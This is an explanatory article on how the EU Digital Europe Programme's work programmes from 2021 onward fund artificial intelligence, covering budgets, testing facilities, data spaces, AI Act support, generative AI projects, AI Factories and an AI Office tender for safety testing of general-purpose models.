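# The EU Digital Europe Programme's work programmes, 2021–2027, and their funding of artificial intelligence

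## How the Digital Europe Programme and its work programmes work

The Digital Europe Programme (DIGITAL) is the European Union's fund for putting digital technology into use. It runs from 2021 to 2027, the same period as the EU's long-term budget, and is worth about EUR 8.1 billion. It funds supercomputers, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, digital skills, digital public services and, since 2023, semiconductors. The European Commission, the EU's executive, spends most of the money through work programmes, which set the topics, budgets and conditions of calls for applicants for two or three years. *Regulation (EU) 2021/694 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) is the programme's legal basis. The Parliament and the Council (the member states' ministers) adopted it on 29 April 2021 and applied it retroactively from 1 January.

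DIGITAL funds deployment and leaves research to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which has about EUR 33 billion for digital topics. In *DIGITAL Europe Day 2025*, a Commission presentation to applicants in Vienna, Maradi (2025) explained that DIGITAL uses recent research results but does not support research. Lawmakers justified the focus on deployment in 2021 by arguing that supercomputing, cybersecurity and AI had matured enough to leave the research phase. This was nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT, and the Commission had to fit generative AI into the programme later.

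### The six Specific Objectives and their budgets

The Regulation divides the money among budget headings called Specific Objectives. There were five at first. Heads of government had cut the total to EUR 7.588 billion in July 2020, according to the European Parliament's *Proposal for a regulation establishing the Digital Europe Programme 2021-2027*, and AI received just over a quarter of it. Lawmakers have changed the split twice since then (amounts in EUR million):

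| Specific Objective | April 2021 | September 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. High Performance Computing | 2,226.9 | 2,019.9 | 2,019.9 |
| 2. Artificial Intelligence | 2,062.0 | 1,664.0 | 1,760.8 |
| 3. Cybersecurity and Trust | 1,649.6 | 1,399.6 | 1,372.0 |
| 4. Advanced Digital Skills | 577.3 | 507.3 | 482.6 |
| 5. Deployment and Best Use of Digital Capacities and Interoperability | 1,072.2 | 1,002.2 | 1,002.2 |
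| 6. Semiconductors | – | 1,575.0 | 1,575.0 |
| Total stated in the Regulation | 7,588.0 | 8,168.0 | 8,168.0 |

The first change came in September 2023, when the European Union adopted the Chips Act, which added the sixth objective. The new objective's budget was EUR 1,575 million. Lawmakers raised the programme's total budget by only EUR 580 million and took the other EUR 995 million from the five existing objectives. They cut the AI budget by EUR 398 million, or 19%, the largest cut to any objective both in euros and in proportion.

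The second change came in December 2024, when the European Union adopted the Cyber Solidarity Act, which set up a reserve of emergency help against cyberattacks. A Commission statement annexed to the European Parliament's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) describes a transfer of EUR 65 million from AI and EUR 22 million from skills to cybersecurity for 2025–2027. Yet compared with 2023, the seven-year AI line rose by EUR 97 million and the cybersecurity line fell by EUR 28 million. In its statement, the Commission gives only the general reason that its estimates had changed as other laws passed. Lawmakers also left the programme's total unchanged, so its six lines now exceed it by about EUR 45 million when added together. The amounts are indicative, and the Commission can propose departures from them in the EU's annual budget. Official roundings of the total also differ. Maradi's slides give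 EUR 8.1 billion, while EUR-Lex's *Digital Europe programme (2021–2027)*, the EU's plain-language summary of the law, gives more than EUR 8.2 billion.

Specific Objective 2, on artificial intelligence, includes building up data resources and libraries of algorithms, making them available to small firms and public bodies, linking AI testing sites, and bringing innovations into commercial use faster. The Commission also uses it to pay for cloud services. For everything funded under this objective, the Commission must write ethical requirements into the work programmes, and it can suspend, reduce or end the funding of a project that breaks them.

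Much of this money pays for shared facilities. A common European data space is a set of rules and infrastructure through which organisations in one sector, such as health or tourism, exchange data. A Testing and Experimentation Facility (TEF) is a network of sites where companies test AI products in realistic conditions before selling them. A European Digital Innovation Hub (EDIH) is a regional centre that helps small firms and public bodies try out and adopt digital technology, including AI. The hubs formally belong to Specific Objective 5, although AI is one of the main things they offer.

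### From the Regulation to a grant

Money takes six steps to reach a project.

1. The Parliament and the Council set the objectives, the seven-year amounts and, in an annex, the kinds of activity that DIGITAL may fund. The Commission can update the annex to keep up with technology, unless either of them objects within two months.
2. Commission officials draft a work programme after consulting the member states, as they did for the European Commission's *Digital Europe WP 2025-2027* (2025). The draft lists each topic with its budget, its funding rate, the organisations that may apply and the criteria for choosing among them.
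3. Representatives of the member states vote on the draft in the Digital Europe Programme Coordination Committee. The Commission then adopts it as a formal decision. This vote gives national governments real weight, since a qualified majority against the draft stops the Commission from adopting it.
4. The Commission publishes calls for proposals on its funding portal. In 2025 it adopted the main work programme on 28 March, published the first calls on 1 April, opened them on 15 April and closed most of them on 2 September.
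5. An evaluation committee, which may consist partly or wholly of outside experts, scores the proposals. It must consider how mature the project is, how sound the plan is and whether the project faces a financial obstacle such as a lack of market finance.
6. The winners sign a grant agreement, and the EU reimburses a share of their costs. A proposal that passed every threshold but missed out for lack of budget can receive a Seal of Excellence, a label that makes it easier to seek money from the EU's regional funds.

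The fifth step includes a question about market finance because a general rule bars work programmes from crowding out private investment. Innovation hubs are selected slightly differently. For the first network, each member state ran its own competition and named candidates, and the Commission could choose only from those.

Once a work programme is in force, the Commission can change its topics or budgets through a later decision, called an amendment. The Commission has used amendments for much of the Digital Europe Programme's response to new developments in AI.

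The programme spends money through both grants and procurement. A grant supports a project that belongs to the applicants, while procurement pays a contractor for something the EU wants for itself or for common use, such as software or a study. The Commission or one of its executive agencies handles both, which EU budget law calls direct management. Under indirect management, the Commission hands the money and the task to another body. For example, the European Space Agency and two weather organisations run Destination Earth, a digital model of the planet, this way.

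The Regulation names procurement as "a primary form" of funding, but grants make up the larger share of AI funding. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025* (2026), the amended programme for 2025–2027, plans EUR 84.4 million in grants and EUR 59.2 million in procurement under Specific Objective 2 for 2026.

### Why there are several work programmes at once

Lawmakers gave different objectives to different bodies, and each body has its own work programme. The Commission writes the main one, which covers AI, skills and digital public services, as well as a few computing, cybersecurity and chips actions. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers, handles most of Specific Objective 1. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre handles most of Specific Objective 3, and the Chips Joint Undertaking handles most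 of Specific Objective 6. The argument for a joint undertaking is that supercomputers are too expensive for countries to plan separately, so governments pool their money with the EU's and decide together. The joint undertaking's governing board, rather than the Commission alone, decides what to fund.

In November 2021, the European Commission adopted the first three work programmes, with a combined budget of EUR 1.98 billion: the main programme, one for cybersecurity and one for the hubs (European Commission, 2021). The hubs' programme ran until 2023, and the Commission has included the hubs in the main programme for 2025–2027.

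Because of this division, the main work programme does not show all of the EU's AI spending under Digital Europe. It holds EUR 1.3 billion, about 41%, of the EUR 3.2 billion left for 2025–2027. EuroHPC has EUR 820 million, which includes funding for the computing power of AI Factories, centres that give AI developers access to supercomputers, data and support. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) confirmed this arrangement by placing AI Factories and the much larger planned AI Gigafactories under Specific Objective 1, the computing heading, rather than Specific Objective 2.

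The main work programme therefore never shows all the AI spending, because it leaves out most of the computers and, in the early years, left out the hubs. Counting all of Specific Objective 2 as AI spending would overstate that part of the total, since it includes data and cloud projects that only partly serve AI. AI courses appear under skills. Any total for "AI in Digital Europe" depends on which of these items are counted.

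### Who pays the rest

Most DIGITAL grants cover half of a project's costs, partly to attract national and private money. The Commission sets the rate for each topic, and the Regulation allows up to 100%.

If a project has EUR 10 million of eligible costs (costs that the grant rules recognise) and a 50% funding rate, DIGITAL pays EUR 5 million and the participants must find the other EUR 5 million. A member state may help them, but EU state aid rules restrict public subsidies for economic activity, roughly the sale of goods or services on a market, because such subsidies can distort competition between companies.

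On a typical topic in the European Commission's table of rates, the member state may contribute up to 25% of the costs for a larger company, or EUR 2.5 million in this example, and the company pays at least EUR 2.5 million. For a small or medium-sized enterprise, the ceiling is 35%, or EUR 3.5 million, which leaves the enterprise at least EUR 1.5 million to pay. If the participants' work is non-economic, as much university teaching and research is, there is no such limit and the state may pay all of the remaining EUR 5 million. The EU budget may never pay for the same cost twice.

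The share of costs that DIGITAL covers varies. In some topics it pays small firms 75%, and the member state may then add only 10%. It pays 100% for support work that serves everyone, such as the centre that advises the data spaces. For testing facilities and innovation hubs, the 2025–2027 table lets a member state match the EU's 50%, so the two together can cover the full cost. This makes both networks depend heavily on national budgets, and a site whose government does not contribute has to find the other half elsewhere.

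### Who may not take part

Organisations in the EU and in associated countries can apply. Associated countries are non-EU countries, such as Ukraine and Türkiye, that have joined the programme by agreement. Article 12 of the Regulation lets the Commission restrict eligibility for security reasons.

Article 12(5) allows the Commission to exclude organisations established in associated countries, and organisations established in the EU but controlled from a third country, such as a French subsidiary of a non-European company. Article 12(6) instead lets the same organisations take part if they meet security requirements set out in the work programme. Lawmakers originally wrote the exclusion for cybersecurity and the conditional rule for computing and AI, and in 2023 they extended the conditional rule to chips. The Cyber Solidarity Act then dropped chips from the text, and the Council of the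 European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) corrects this omission as an obvious error.

Since December 2025, the Commission has been able to apply the outright exclusion under any objective, including AI, to actions on technology with dual-use (civilian and military) potential. Such restrictions must be proportionate and apply only where strictly necessary. Much of AI could count as dual-use, so the exclusion's effect on AI funding will depend largely on how the Commission interprets those limits.

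The European Commission's main reason is that a foreign government could use its surveillance laws to obtain sensitive European data from a company under its jurisdiction, including data held by the company's EU subsidiary, without the people concerned ever knowing. It concedes that a European company with an office abroad might receive such a demand too, but argues that only a company with headquarters outside the EU can face a direct conflict between its home law and EU law. The Commission also cites supply chain security and the risk that sensitive technology leaks to countries that merge civilian and military development.

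The Cyber Solidarity Act made an exception to the exclusion of foreign-controlled firms. It allows those based in the EU into certain cybersecurity actions if there is a real risk that European-controlled firms cannot provide what is needed. The AI topics have less need of such an exception as long as the Commission keeps them under Article 12(6), which admits foreign-controlled firms that can give the required guarantees.

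### Timeline of the main work programmes

The European Commission's list shows no amendments to the first main work programme. For 2023–2024, it includes a text already marked as amended and three later amendments.

| Main work programme | Adopted | Later amendments |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | November 2021 | None listed |
| 2023–2024 | March 2023 | March 2024, September 2024, May 2025 |
| 2025–2027 | 28 March 2025 | 6 October 2025, 19 March 2026 |

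## The 2021–2022 work programme: testing facilities and data spaces

On 10 November 2021 the Commission adopted the first main work programme, as decision C(2021) 7914, with EUR 1,383 million for two years. About a tenth of this was for AI under that name. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2021-2022* (2021) has ten budget lines:

| Budget line | EUR million |
|---|---|
| Data spaces and cloud | 410 |
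| Digital public services and digital identity | 186.15 |
| Quantum communication | 170 |
| Advanced digital skills | 166 |
| Destination Earth | 155 |
| Artificial intelligence | 139 |
| Confidence in the digital transformation (mainly online safety) | 40.5 |
| Programme support | 40.2 |
| Blockchain | 38 |
| Investment platform for digital technologies | 38 |

A planned quantum communication network for exchanging encryption keys received more funding than the AI budget line. The programme's total AI spending was higher than that line, because the Commission put several AI projects under other headings.

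*European Commission plans to invest €1.98 billion to accelerate digital transition* (Mangin, 2021) gives the budgets of the two smaller programmes adopted with the main one as EUR 269 million for cybersecurity, until the end of 2022, and EUR 329 million for the innovation hubs, until the end of 2023. EuroHPC was to have a further EUR 556 million or so for supercomputing in 2021 and 2022. The European Commission's overview of work programmes lists no amendment, but the Commission offers an amending annex for download beside the main programme, so the November 2021 budgets may not be final.

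### The AI topics

The AI budget line funds four testing facilities and an online platform, whose budgets total exactly EUR 139 million. The Commission counted a fifth facility, for edge AI, under data and cloud, with a budget of EUR 78 million. Including it brings the total to EUR 217 million, or 16% of the programme.

| Topic | EU contribution (EUR million) | Planned duration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing facility for manufacturing | 30 | 60 months |
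| Testing facility for health | 30 | 48–60 months |
| Testing facility for agri-food | 30 | 60 months |
| Testing facility for smart cities and communities | 20 | 48–60 months |
| AI-on-demand platform, preparation | 1 | 6–9 months |
| AI-on-demand platform, deployment | 28 | 48 months |
| Testing facility for edge AI (cloud budget) | 78 | 30 months |

The Commission argued that the facilities were needed because European developers had working prototypes but struggled to get them to market. It cited the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals could not use many AI health care tools that worked in the laboratory because nobody had tested them in real conditions or certified them.

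The manufacturing facility gives developers access to model factories with machine tools, conveyors and automated warehouses. Its priorities are flexible production, robots that work safely beside people, and the reuse of materials. Developers at the health facility work with hospitals and care centres, possibly with real patients, on uses ranging from finding tumours in scans to robotic surgery. The smart cities facility covers transport, energy, construction and environmental protection. It also offers digital twins, which are computer models of real places that a city can use to test, for example, a new way of managing traffic.

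Edge AI runs on the device that collects the data, such as a car or a medical implant, instead of in a distant data centre. The facility for it received the programme's largest single grant for AI testing. It is a pilot line for designing and making prototype chips, so much of the grant buys semiconductor equipment. *Digital Europe work programme includes Edge AI TEF* (2021), by the electronics industry association AENEAS, describes a service for everyone from chip manufacturers to start-ups, with small firms gaining access through the innovation hubs.

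The AI-on-demand platform is an online catalogue and marketplace of AI tools made in Europe. It started under Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that preceded Horizon Europe. The Commission wanted companies and public bodies to use it too, and planned quality checks on the tools and help with buying and installing them. It set aside EUR 1 million to find out what these users needed and EUR 28 million to develop the platform to meet those needs.

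The European Commission (2020) had envisaged about EUR 1.5 billion from Digital Europe for AI testing sites. The five facilities received EUR 188 million in the first work programme, about an eighth of that, though later work programmes could add more.

### How the agri-food facility works

The Commission holds a call for proposals to choose the consortium that runs each facility. The agri-food call was open from 22 February to 17 May 2022, according to the Digital Europe Programme's *Testing and Experimentation Facility for Agri-Food*. The winning project operates as agrifoodTEF.

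A company that has built a weeding robot, for example, can use the facility to test whether the robot works on a real farm and keeps working over long periods. Other tests can cover fertilising, sowing, sensor data, greenhouses and livestock, and the consortium could extend the service to food processing and retail. The facility provides laboratories, computing power, 5G connections and labelled data. Its staff can also advise on certification and legal compliance.

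The product must already be fairly mature. The European Commission's *Testing and experimentation facilities* gives the range as technology readiness levels 6 to 8 on a nine-level scale. Level 6 means the technology has been demonstrated in a relevant environment, and level 8 means the system is complete and qualified. The facilities can also support regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer tests a product under the supervision of the competent authority.

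When the facilities launched, FIWARE, an open-source software foundation, compared them to Euro NCAP, the programme that crash-tests cars. Both involve realistic testing, but Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings for car buyers, while the facilities provide a service to developers who choose to use them.

According to the European Digital Innovation Hubs' *Testing and experimentation facilities*, the EU's EUR 30 million covers half the cost of the agri-food facility, and the rest can come from national or regional budgets, other EU funds or the partners' own resources.

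Applicants also had to plan how the facility would support itself after EU funding stopped, but the Commission did not prescribe a method. Charging developers more is one option, but it is hard to reconcile with another aim of the call, to produce AI that small farms can afford. The facilities were still working on the problem in autumn 2026, more than three years into five years of funding. CoordinaTEF's *Europe’s AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities at the European AI Innovation Month* (2026), from the project that coordinates the four facilities, lists their long-term sustainability on the agenda of a meeting in Brussels on 18 November.

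### "Trustworthy AI" before the AI Act

The Commission promised "trustworthy" AI throughout the work programme, at a time when no EU law said what an AI system had to do to deserve the word. It had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating it. The work programme relies instead on seven requirements that the Commission had endorsed in 2019, when its expert group on AI published ethics guidelines:

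- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The guidelines were voluntary. In its White Paper on AI of February 2020, the Commission had combined them with a broader policy in which public money would help build an "ecosystem of excellence" and regulation would create an "ecosystem of trust". The testing facilities were part of both efforts, since the Commission expected them to help companies prepare for the AI Act and to contribute to certification schemes.

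The Commission largely left it to the projects to decide which tools qualified. The EUR 1 million preparatory project for the AI-on-demand platform had to devise a way of guaranteeing that the tools offered were trustworthy and "made in Europe", and the deployment project then had to apply it.

The Commission applied the security conditions of Article 12(6) to foreign-controlled organisations in all the AI topics. It did so because people who run a testing facility see confidential data and algorithms before a product reaches the market.

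### Data spaces

The Commission wanted developers at the testing facilities to train and check their systems on data from the common European data spaces. It budgeted EUR 206 million for the data spaces and related support, one and a half times the budget for the AI line.

The type of project funded depended on the state of each sector. In tourism and skills, the Commission offered EUR 1 million each for 12-month projects to list existing data sources and draft a design for a future data space. In other sectors it funded working systems, including EUR 18 million to connect collections of cancer images across borders and EUR 8 million for the media. A Data Spaces Support Centre received EUR 14 million to develop common standards so that data could move between sectors. Another EUR 20 million was to help public bodies make their data, such as weather and mobility records, easier for machines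 to read.

The programme also covered AI for the police. The Commission budgeted EUR 8 million for a data space in which law enforcement authorities could train and test algorithms, partly on anonymised or pseudonymised data from real operations. Authorities could not use it to share data for investigations. Under a different heading, the Commission budgeted EUR 5 million for pilot projects to test AI in police forces.

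The language data space came closest to what people now call generative AI. A year before ChatGPT was released, the Commission was planning to collect text, audio and video for "large multimodal language models" and to list the datasets such models would need. The contract was worth EUR 6 million, or 0.4% of the work programme. It included working with member states and industry to create the models, but on that budget most of the computing would have to come from elsewhere.

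The parts of this plan depended heavily on each other. The Commission set aside EUR 65 million for open-source software to connect cloud services and data spaces, and wanted the data spaces to run on it if possible. But it was buying the software while also funding the data spaces, and the testing facilities were supposed to use data from those spaces. A delay in one project could easily delay the others.

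### The innovation hubs

The testing facilities are for companies that develop AI products, and the hubs are mainly for organisations that may want to use those products. At a hub, a small firm or a town council can try out technology, train its staff, look for finance and meet possible suppliers.

AI help at a hub can mean advice on which tasks to automate, a trial of a tool or an introduction to a specialised testing site. The Commission also wanted the AI-on-demand platform to supply the hubs with tools and teach their staff how to use AI, so that they could pass the knowledge on. More than 90% of hubs say they have AI competences, according to the European Commission (2024), but this figure is self-reported and does not measure how much of their work concerns AI.

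The hubs had more than twice the budget of the AI line, although theirs covered three years instead of two.

### What the EU got by 2024

The Commission, the member states and 128 partners launched the four sectoral facilities in Copenhagen on 27 June 2023, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions* (2023). This was more than nineteen months after the work programme. Digital Europe provides EUR 110 million over five years, and other sources provide about the same amount. The facilities have sites in 16 member states, and all four were still running in October 2026.

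In its replies to the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, the European Commission said the hubs and testing facilities were fully operational as of March 2024. It also reported that the AI-on-demand platform offered 193,510 "AI assets", a measure of supply rather than use. Three of Digital Europe's fourteen official performance indicators concern AI, including one on the use of the testing facilities, but the Commission gave no user numbers in these replies.

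The European Court of Auditors was much more critical in special report 08/2024, published in May 2024. It found that EU-funded infrastructure such as the testing facilities, the data spaces and the platform had been "slow to get off the ground". According to a news report on Nordot, the auditors attributed the delay partly to the late adoption of Digital Europe and saw no significant results by the time of the audit.

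The audit is good evidence that the EU started late, but weak evidence about whether the facilities work. *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts* (Pingen, 2024) dates the audit's review of EU coordination and regulation to 2018–2023, and the facilities opened only in mid-2023. The Commission similarly replied that an AI ecosystem takes time to build and that the benefits would appear over the following months and years. But it weakened its case by calling the infrastructure fully operational in one passage and "in different phases of implementation" in another.

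The auditors and the Commission also disagreed about funding. According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), the auditors found that the EU had underspent on AI by EUR 600 million because Horizon Europe started late. The Commission answered that calls under Horizon Europe and Digital Europe in 2021–2022 had mobilised more than EUR 3 billion for AI, well above its target of EUR 1 billion a year. Both claims could be true, because money offered in calls may not have been spent.

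The Commission's answer on private investment is less convincing. The auditors found that the Commission had not significantly increased private co-financing of AI research projects. It responded partly by citing Digital Europe, where it put the private share at 50% or more in most cases. But when the EU pays half the cost of a testing facility, national and regional governments can pay much of the rest, so companies do not necessarily contribute 50%.

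The European Commission accepted the auditors' recommendation to give small firms a single access point to AI infrastructure by mid-2026, and proposed using the hubs for this. It refused to agree AI investment targets for each member state, arguing that these could fragment investment and duplicate work. It also rejected AI-specific performance targets and a common method of labelling AI spending across the EU budget. It argued that the EU institutions had agreed to track spending on climate, biodiversity and gender equality, and that adding AI would increase the reporting burden.

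## The 2023–2024 work programme and its amendments: generative AI, the AI Act and AI Factories

The Commission adopted the second main work programme on 24 March 2023, as decision C(2023) 1862. Its two-year budget of EUR 909.5 million was about a third smaller than the first programme's, partly because the Commission had moved the quantum communication network, with its budget, to another EU initiative. The European Commission's announcement, *€1.3 billion from the Digital Europe Programme for Europe's digital transition* (2023), describes the aim as continuing and developing the work started in 2021–2022.

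The announcement's AI examples are faster adoption by companies, virtual reality for cities and computer models of the human body. It does not mention generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), although ChatGPT had been public for almost four months. The first calls offered EUR 18 million for AI, EUbusiness reported. According to Luxinnovation, Luxembourg's innovation agency, their AI topics were coordination of the testing facilities and a virtual reality project called CitiVerse.

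### The December 2023 amendment

On 14 December 2023 the Commission replaced the text with an amended one, C(2023) 8620. It raised the total to EUR 983 million and gave generative AI its own section. Agence Europe's *'Digital Europe', European Commission earmarks a budget of €762.7 million* (2023) put the main programme's share of the 2024 money at nearly EUR 549 million. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2023-2024* (2023), the amended text, contains these AI topics:

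| Topic | EU contribution (EUR million) |
|---|---|
| Coordination of the testing facilities | 3 |
| CitiVerse | 15 |
| Networked local digital twins | 20 |
| Platform for virtual human twins | 24 |
| Health data bodies and AI in healthcare | 4 |
| AI for quantum-enhanced MRI scans | 5 |
| Support for the AI Act (four actions) | 10 |
| Alliance for Language Technologies | 24 |
| Open-source foundation model | 25 |
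| **Total** | **130** |

The AI strand therefore comes to EUR 130 million, or 13% of the programme. In 2021–2022 it was EUR 139 million (10%), or EUR 217 million (16%) including the edge AI facility. The amount fell even though the Commission had a much stronger reason to spend on AI by the end of 2023.

Even EUR 130 million is a generous count, because EUR 59 million of it is for CitiVerse, the local digital twins and the virtual human twins, which are mainly about simulation or virtual reality. CitiVerse was to let residents explore a virtual version of their town, for example for planning or tourism. The local digital twins project was to connect city models across the EU and add AI tools for testing urban policies. Its winner had to pass on at least 85% of the project's EUR 20 million to smaller projects through its own call. The virtual human twins platform was for researchers and doctors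 who build models of disease, and AI was one of several technologies it would use.

The testing facilities, which had dominated the first programme's AI spending, received only EUR 3 million more. They already had multi-year grants. The new money paid for CoordinaTEF, whose tasks included sales strategies, price lists and a unit to help the facilities obtain national co-funding.

Generative AI received EUR 49 million. Most of this money probably came from elsewhere in the programme, because the total budget rose by EUR 73.5 million and EUR 67 million of the amended budget is for the Chips Fund, which invests in semiconductor companies under the Chips Act. Without that fund, the programme grew by only EUR 6.5 million. The Commission justified the security conditions on the generative AI topics partly by citing the EU's Economic Security Strategy of June 2023, so it must have written at least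 that part after March.

### Support for the AI Act

The Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the AI Act a few days before the December amendment. The amended text still treats the law as a proposal, and the Commission had to design its support without knowing the final wording. It planned four actions:

- **AI Innovation Accelerator (EUR 6 million).** This project develops prototype tools that help a company work out which risk category its AI system belongs to and check whether the system complies. It also offers training and answers individual questions, mainly for small firms and public bodies with few resources.
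- **Coordination of regulatory sandboxes (EUR 2 million).** The project gives the national authorities that run the sandboxes common procedures and a shared information platform.
- **Pilot for Union Testing Facilities (EUR 1.5 million).** These would help national authorities check AI systems that are already on the market, whereas the similarly named Testing and Experimentation Facilities serve developers before a sale.
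- **EU database of high-risk AI systems (EUR 0.5 million).** Providers must register such systems, and the public can look them up.

The accelerator and the sandbox project depend on each other. Companies in the sandboxes try out the accelerator's draft tools, and the accelerator then revises the tools to fix the problems they find. This is a sensible way to develop guidance for a new law, but the European Commission gave both projects only two years. Both also had to follow technical standards that the European standards bodies were still writing, so a late standard would leave them little time to test anything against it.

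The sums are small for a law that covers the whole EU market. CitiVerse alone received one and a half times as much as all four actions combined.

### Generative AI: the language alliance and the foundation model

In January 2024 the Commission presented an AI innovation package for start-ups and small firms. Its main document, *On boosting startups and innovation* (European Commission, 2024), sets out plans to give young companies the data, computing power, algorithms and skilled people they need to build advanced AI. As part of the package, the Commission also launched GenAI4EU, an initiative to fund generative AI applications in European industry and public services.

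For Digital Europe, the package mostly presented money the Commission had already allocated as part of a political initiative. The December amendment, a month earlier, had included the two generative AI topics and their budgets. The calls followed in 2024.

The Commission gave two reasons for these topics in the amended programme. Most advances in generative AI came from outside Europe, and the resulting models did not cover all languages equally well. Both topics concern foundation models, large general models that others can adapt. Fine-tuning adapts such a model by training it further on a smaller set of data, such as Latvian legal texts. Because this costs far less than building a model from scratch, the Commission thought it would suit small firms.

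**The Alliance for Language Technologies** received EUR 24 million. Of this, EUR 20 million was for collecting language data from companies, universities and public bodies, and fine-tuning existing models for particular languages and industries. The data had to cover all the official languages of the member states and comply with copyright and data protection law. Small firms could also receive funding and technical help to adapt models themselves. The other EUR 4 million was for bringing together developers, users and national initiatives.

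The Commission expected member states to lead this work, and the second part was open only to consortia of their representatives. In February 2024, a group of member states set up ALT-EDIC, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) with its seat in France. An EDIC is a legal body for joint digital projects. Only member states can apply to form one, and the Commission must approve it. An EDIC must compete for Digital Europe grants like any other applicant. ALT-EDIC went on to coordinate LLMs4EU, the project for the data and fine-tuning work.

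**The open-source foundation model** had a budget of EUR 25 million. The Commission asked for one large language model, scaled up from an existing European one, that companies and public services could fine-tune. It wanted the training data and algorithms published along with the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Developers of "open" models often publish only the weights. The Commission offered to pay 75% of small firms' costs and 50% of everyone else's.

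The winning project was OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of universities, companies and computing centres led by Charles University in Prague. It started in February 2025 with a budget of EUR 37.4 million, of which Digital Europe pays EUR 20.6 million.

Neither budget had to cover computing, the main cost of a large model, because the European Commission expected EuroHPC to provide time on its supercomputers. This leaves more of the grant money for other work, but the projects' progress depends on how much computing time they get.

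The Commission's conditions for the model are hard to reconcile. It wanted an open licence so that as many companies as possible would use the model, but for security reasons it also wanted a European entity free of foreign control to license the model "to European actors". An open-source licence normally lets anyone in the world use, change and pass on the work, so requiring a European licensor does little to restrict the model to Europeans if the licence really is open. Most developers would not call the model open source if its licence covered only Europeans.

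### AI Factories

The innovation package also included a proposal to amend the regulation governing the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. EuroHPC had bought supercomputers mainly for scientific research, but start-ups wanting to train AI models needed different machines and more help using them. The Council adopted the amendment in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1732, which added AI Factories to EuroHPC's tasks and allowed it to buy supercomputers designed for AI. EuroHPC funds the factories mainly through its own work programme.

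An AI Factory combines several things around one EuroHPC supercomputer:

- an AI-optimised supercomputer, designed mainly for training large general-purpose models
- a data centre connected to it
- facilities for programming and training courses
- supercomputing, AI and data specialists who help users

For many users, the staff matter as much as the machine. A start-up that has only rented cloud computing may not know how to run a training job across thousands of processors, and it may also lack the data its model needs.

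EuroHPC chooses the sites through a competition among "hosting entities", the computing centres that house and operate its machines. A centre can propose a new supercomputer or an upgrade to one it already has. EuroHPC judges the proposal's technical quality, the centre's experience and the likely effect on European AI. The machine must be in an EU member state, although some non-EU countries also take part in EuroHPC.

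EuroHPC opened the first call in September 2024. Digital Europe and Horizon Europe made close to EUR 1 billion available, more than seven times the main programme's whole AI strand for 2023–2024, and the participating member states were to match it. EuroHPC selected seven sites in December 2024, six more in March 2025 and another six in October 2025, for a total of 19. After selection, a centre that is buying a new machine still has to procure and install it.

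In May 2025 the Commission amended the main 2023–2024 work programme again, two months after adopting its successor. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision C(2023) 1862* (2025) gives EuroHPC EUR 20 million for AI-optimised supercomputers, about 2% of the amount in the September 2024 call.

The same amendment brought generative AI into Destination Earth, the digital model of the planet. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts is to work towards a foundation model for weather and climate, and to use language models to make the digital twins easier to query. It also plans a climate emulator, a fast approximation of a full climate simulation that lets users explore "what if" scenarios. The European Commission set Destination Earth's budget at EUR 111.3 million, compared with EUR 90 million in the December 2023 text,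 but did not specify how much of this is for AI. The work fits a deployment programme fairly well because weather services already have the data, the users and a way of checking forecasts.

### The Paris summit and the AI safety contracts

The Commission amended the programme twice between December 2023 and May 2025, in March and September 2024. The September amendment added two actions, an app for verifying users' ages online and support for the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the third in a series of international summits on AI. The European Commission's *New Amendment to the Digital Europe Programme Work Programme 2023-2024* (2024) does not give the amount of support for the summit.

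In July 2025, with the AI Act in force, the Commission's AI Office opened a tender for technical help in supervising the most powerful AI models. *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), published by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, identified Digital Europe as the source of the money. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the value at EUR 9.08 million. The contracts most likely belong to the 2025–2027 work programme, which was already in force, because the AI Act actions in the December 2023 text include nothing like them.

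The Act gives the AI Office power to monitor the providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models themselves and require providers to reduce risks. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the tender notice, divides the work into six lots. Five each cover one kind of risk:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
2. cyberattacks
3. loss of control over AI systems
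4. harmful manipulation of people
5. sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way AI and society interact

The sixth funds software and cloud support for testing models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps instead of answering a single question.

For each risk, the contractor first holds workshops with the AI Office to describe how a model could cause harm and at what point the danger would become unacceptable. It then prepares tests for the warning signs, some of them existing public tests and others new and private to the Commission. Keeping a test private makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass it. The contractor can also carry out red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful.

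A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the CBRN contract (FAR.AI Staff, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. The work is to last three years. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on manipulation.

The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, which urged AI safety organisations to bid, lists the CBRN lot at EUR 1.8 million and the cyberattack lot at EUR 2 million. Over three years, the CBRN lot comes to EUR 600,000 a year for threat models, tests and assessments of frontier models. That can pay for a small expert team but probably not for repeated large studies with human participants, so the AI Office will still depend heavily on its own staff and on what developers report.

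### The interim evaluation

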